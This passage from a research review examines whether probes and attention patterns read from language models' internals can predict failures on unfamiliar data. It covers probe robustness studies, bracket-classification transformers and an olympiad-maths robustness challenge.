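The largest of these tests of probes is *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), which trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers. The researchers kept the test questions fixed and trained the probes on data that was less and less like those questions. They scored each probe by discarding answers, starting with those it rated least reliable, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 to discarding them in the best possible order. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, using a simple probe on a middle layer and the probability the model assigned to its whole answer.

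| Probe's training data | Probe, short answers | Probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Range of other data sets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
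| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the model's internals added a little information beyond the answer's probability when the probe was trained on the same data set, and almost none otherwise. Of eleven probing methods tested across two models, only one, which combined a probe with the answer's probability, beat that probability alone on unfamiliar data, and only in one setting (0.59 to 0.57). For long answers, the probability was useless for predicting failures, so a probe trained on the same data set added information, but it lost most of its advantage on other data. Grading the long answers with a language model gave somewhat better results, between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar data.

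Confidence could not become a worse predictor of failure in this experiment, because it needs no training and the test questions never changed. The same is nearly true of the comparison between programming languages, where the average covers the same languages before and after the shift. Huang and colleagues changed the inputs, so confidence could become a worse predictor in their tests. A predictor in real use may face unfamiliar inputs and mismatched training data at once.

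Choices that matter little on familiar data, such as which layer to probe, can matter a great deal on other data, so testing only on familiar data gives developers little warning. A probe on Llama's last layer scored 0.54 for short answers when trained and tested on the same data set, not far below the middle-layer probe. When trained on one other data set for the same task, it scored −0.12, compared with 0.26 for the middle layer.

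Activations still seem to contain information about correctness on new data. Stacey and colleagues found that probes worked well again when trained and tested on each data set separately, so the relation between activations and correctness must differ between data sets. But a probe's score can also fall simply because the new data contain less information about the quantity it predicts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines models trained on a statistical task, where the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on shifted data. This drop could have that cause, or the model could represent the quantity less well. Researchers need to estimate how much any predictor could recover from the data before they attribute the drop to the model's representation.

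*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's commercial Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

### Attention patterns that foretell a rule

All the predictors above use activations from the same inputs they are applied to. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a stricter test, examining models only on inputs like those seen in training. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts.

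The rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but in an order that leaves some unmatched. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but 66 of them accepted every such new string, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 classified the new strings almost entirely by their first bracket. That rule would have failed on the training data, so these models must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

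To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers measured how much attention its heads gave to each bracket when the model reached the end of a string. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation, because by then there are two closing brackets and only one opening one. The attention of some heads consistently distinguishes violations from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so its absence is weaker evidence of which rule a model will follow than its presence.

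On models held out at random, this internal sign predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.85. A model's depth, number of heads and penalty on large weights gave 0.95, so a developer who knew these settings would not have needed to examine the model's internals. The internal sign was more useful for models trained in an unfamiliar way. When the researchers held out all models with a particular combination of depth and penalty, it gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the settings.

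Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head tend to follow the nesting rule, but this change made them follow it more. The researchers conclude that an attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule even when the pattern makes the model less likely to follow it. But they got this result when they classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as a real prediction requires, forcing even attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the first type switch to the opposite pattern on new strings, which may explain part of the difference.

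Their second task is a cleaner example of prediction without causation. They trained 79 models to turn statements into questions, using sentences for which moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Whether a model had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which rule it would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing this attention pattern changed how often the models followed the main-auxiliary rule by less than one percentage point on average. The models therefore didn't need the pattern, though backup components may have compensated for its removal.

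Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings, but the two groups predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many models trained on the same task. In that setting, a pattern can be a by-product of learning one rule and so indicate which rule a model has learned. Huang and colleagues predict individual answers from a single model. A developer with one large model has no such set of models to compare, and a readable pattern in a single network may mean nothing. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that a network can have any attention patterns while its final weights ignore them, and gives examples of misleading patterns in networks trained on brackets.

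### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The competition that Štefánik and colleagues organised in 2026 applies the stricter test to large models and olympiad mathematics. Each item is a triple (X, M, Δ), where X is a problem, M is a model that solves it, and Δ is a type of change, such as renaming variables or adding distracting text. The entrant has to say whether M's answer is robust to Δ. In the formal rule, the label is

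0 if M solves X but fails most of the variants in Δ, and 1 otherwise.

The accompanying text is stricter and requires M to solve every variant. If M solved seven of ten variants, its answer would be robust under the formula but not under the text. The organisers planned to exclude unclear cases, which should make this difference less important.

They planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published online, with 150 for training and 30 for a hidden test. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training items and 240 test items. The test may be less precise than one with 240 independent items, because if robustness depends mainly on the problem, the models will tend to share a label on each problem, and the effective number of items could be close to 30. The accuracy of a method that only guessed would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

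Before the competition, the organisers tested two baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, dividing a sample of the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn. A probe on the last token of the input reached up to 58.37% (±7.5), and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached up to 69.23% (±10.13). Guessing would give 50%. The ranges overlap, and both scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several classifiers. There is still no sign that this simple probe beats the confidence-based classifier. The rules also allow entrants to use any statistics of the model's outputs, so a method could win without reading activations.

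On the challenge's website, Štefánik and colleagues list 25 October 2026 as the entry deadline and 11 December as the workshop date. No final results appear to be public as of 5 December.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) predicts robustness from a problem's difficulty, measured by how long a reference model reasons about it. Linear probes are trained to estimate that length from the evaluated model's activations on the prompt. The method needs no robustness labels for training and only one pass through the model. It rests on the claim that robustness behaves like a property of the problem, which fits the evidence from code.

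The entry also found that one type of change, adding a contradictory premise, determined most of the competition's labels. A problem with a contradictory premise is arguably unsolvable, like two of the organisers' examples mentioned earlier, so these labels may not measure brittleness in the usual sense. In labels based on MATH, another problem set, most failures came from moving the same mathematics to a different setting. Predictors trained on the MATH labels did not transfer to the competition because they had learned to predict a different kind of failure.
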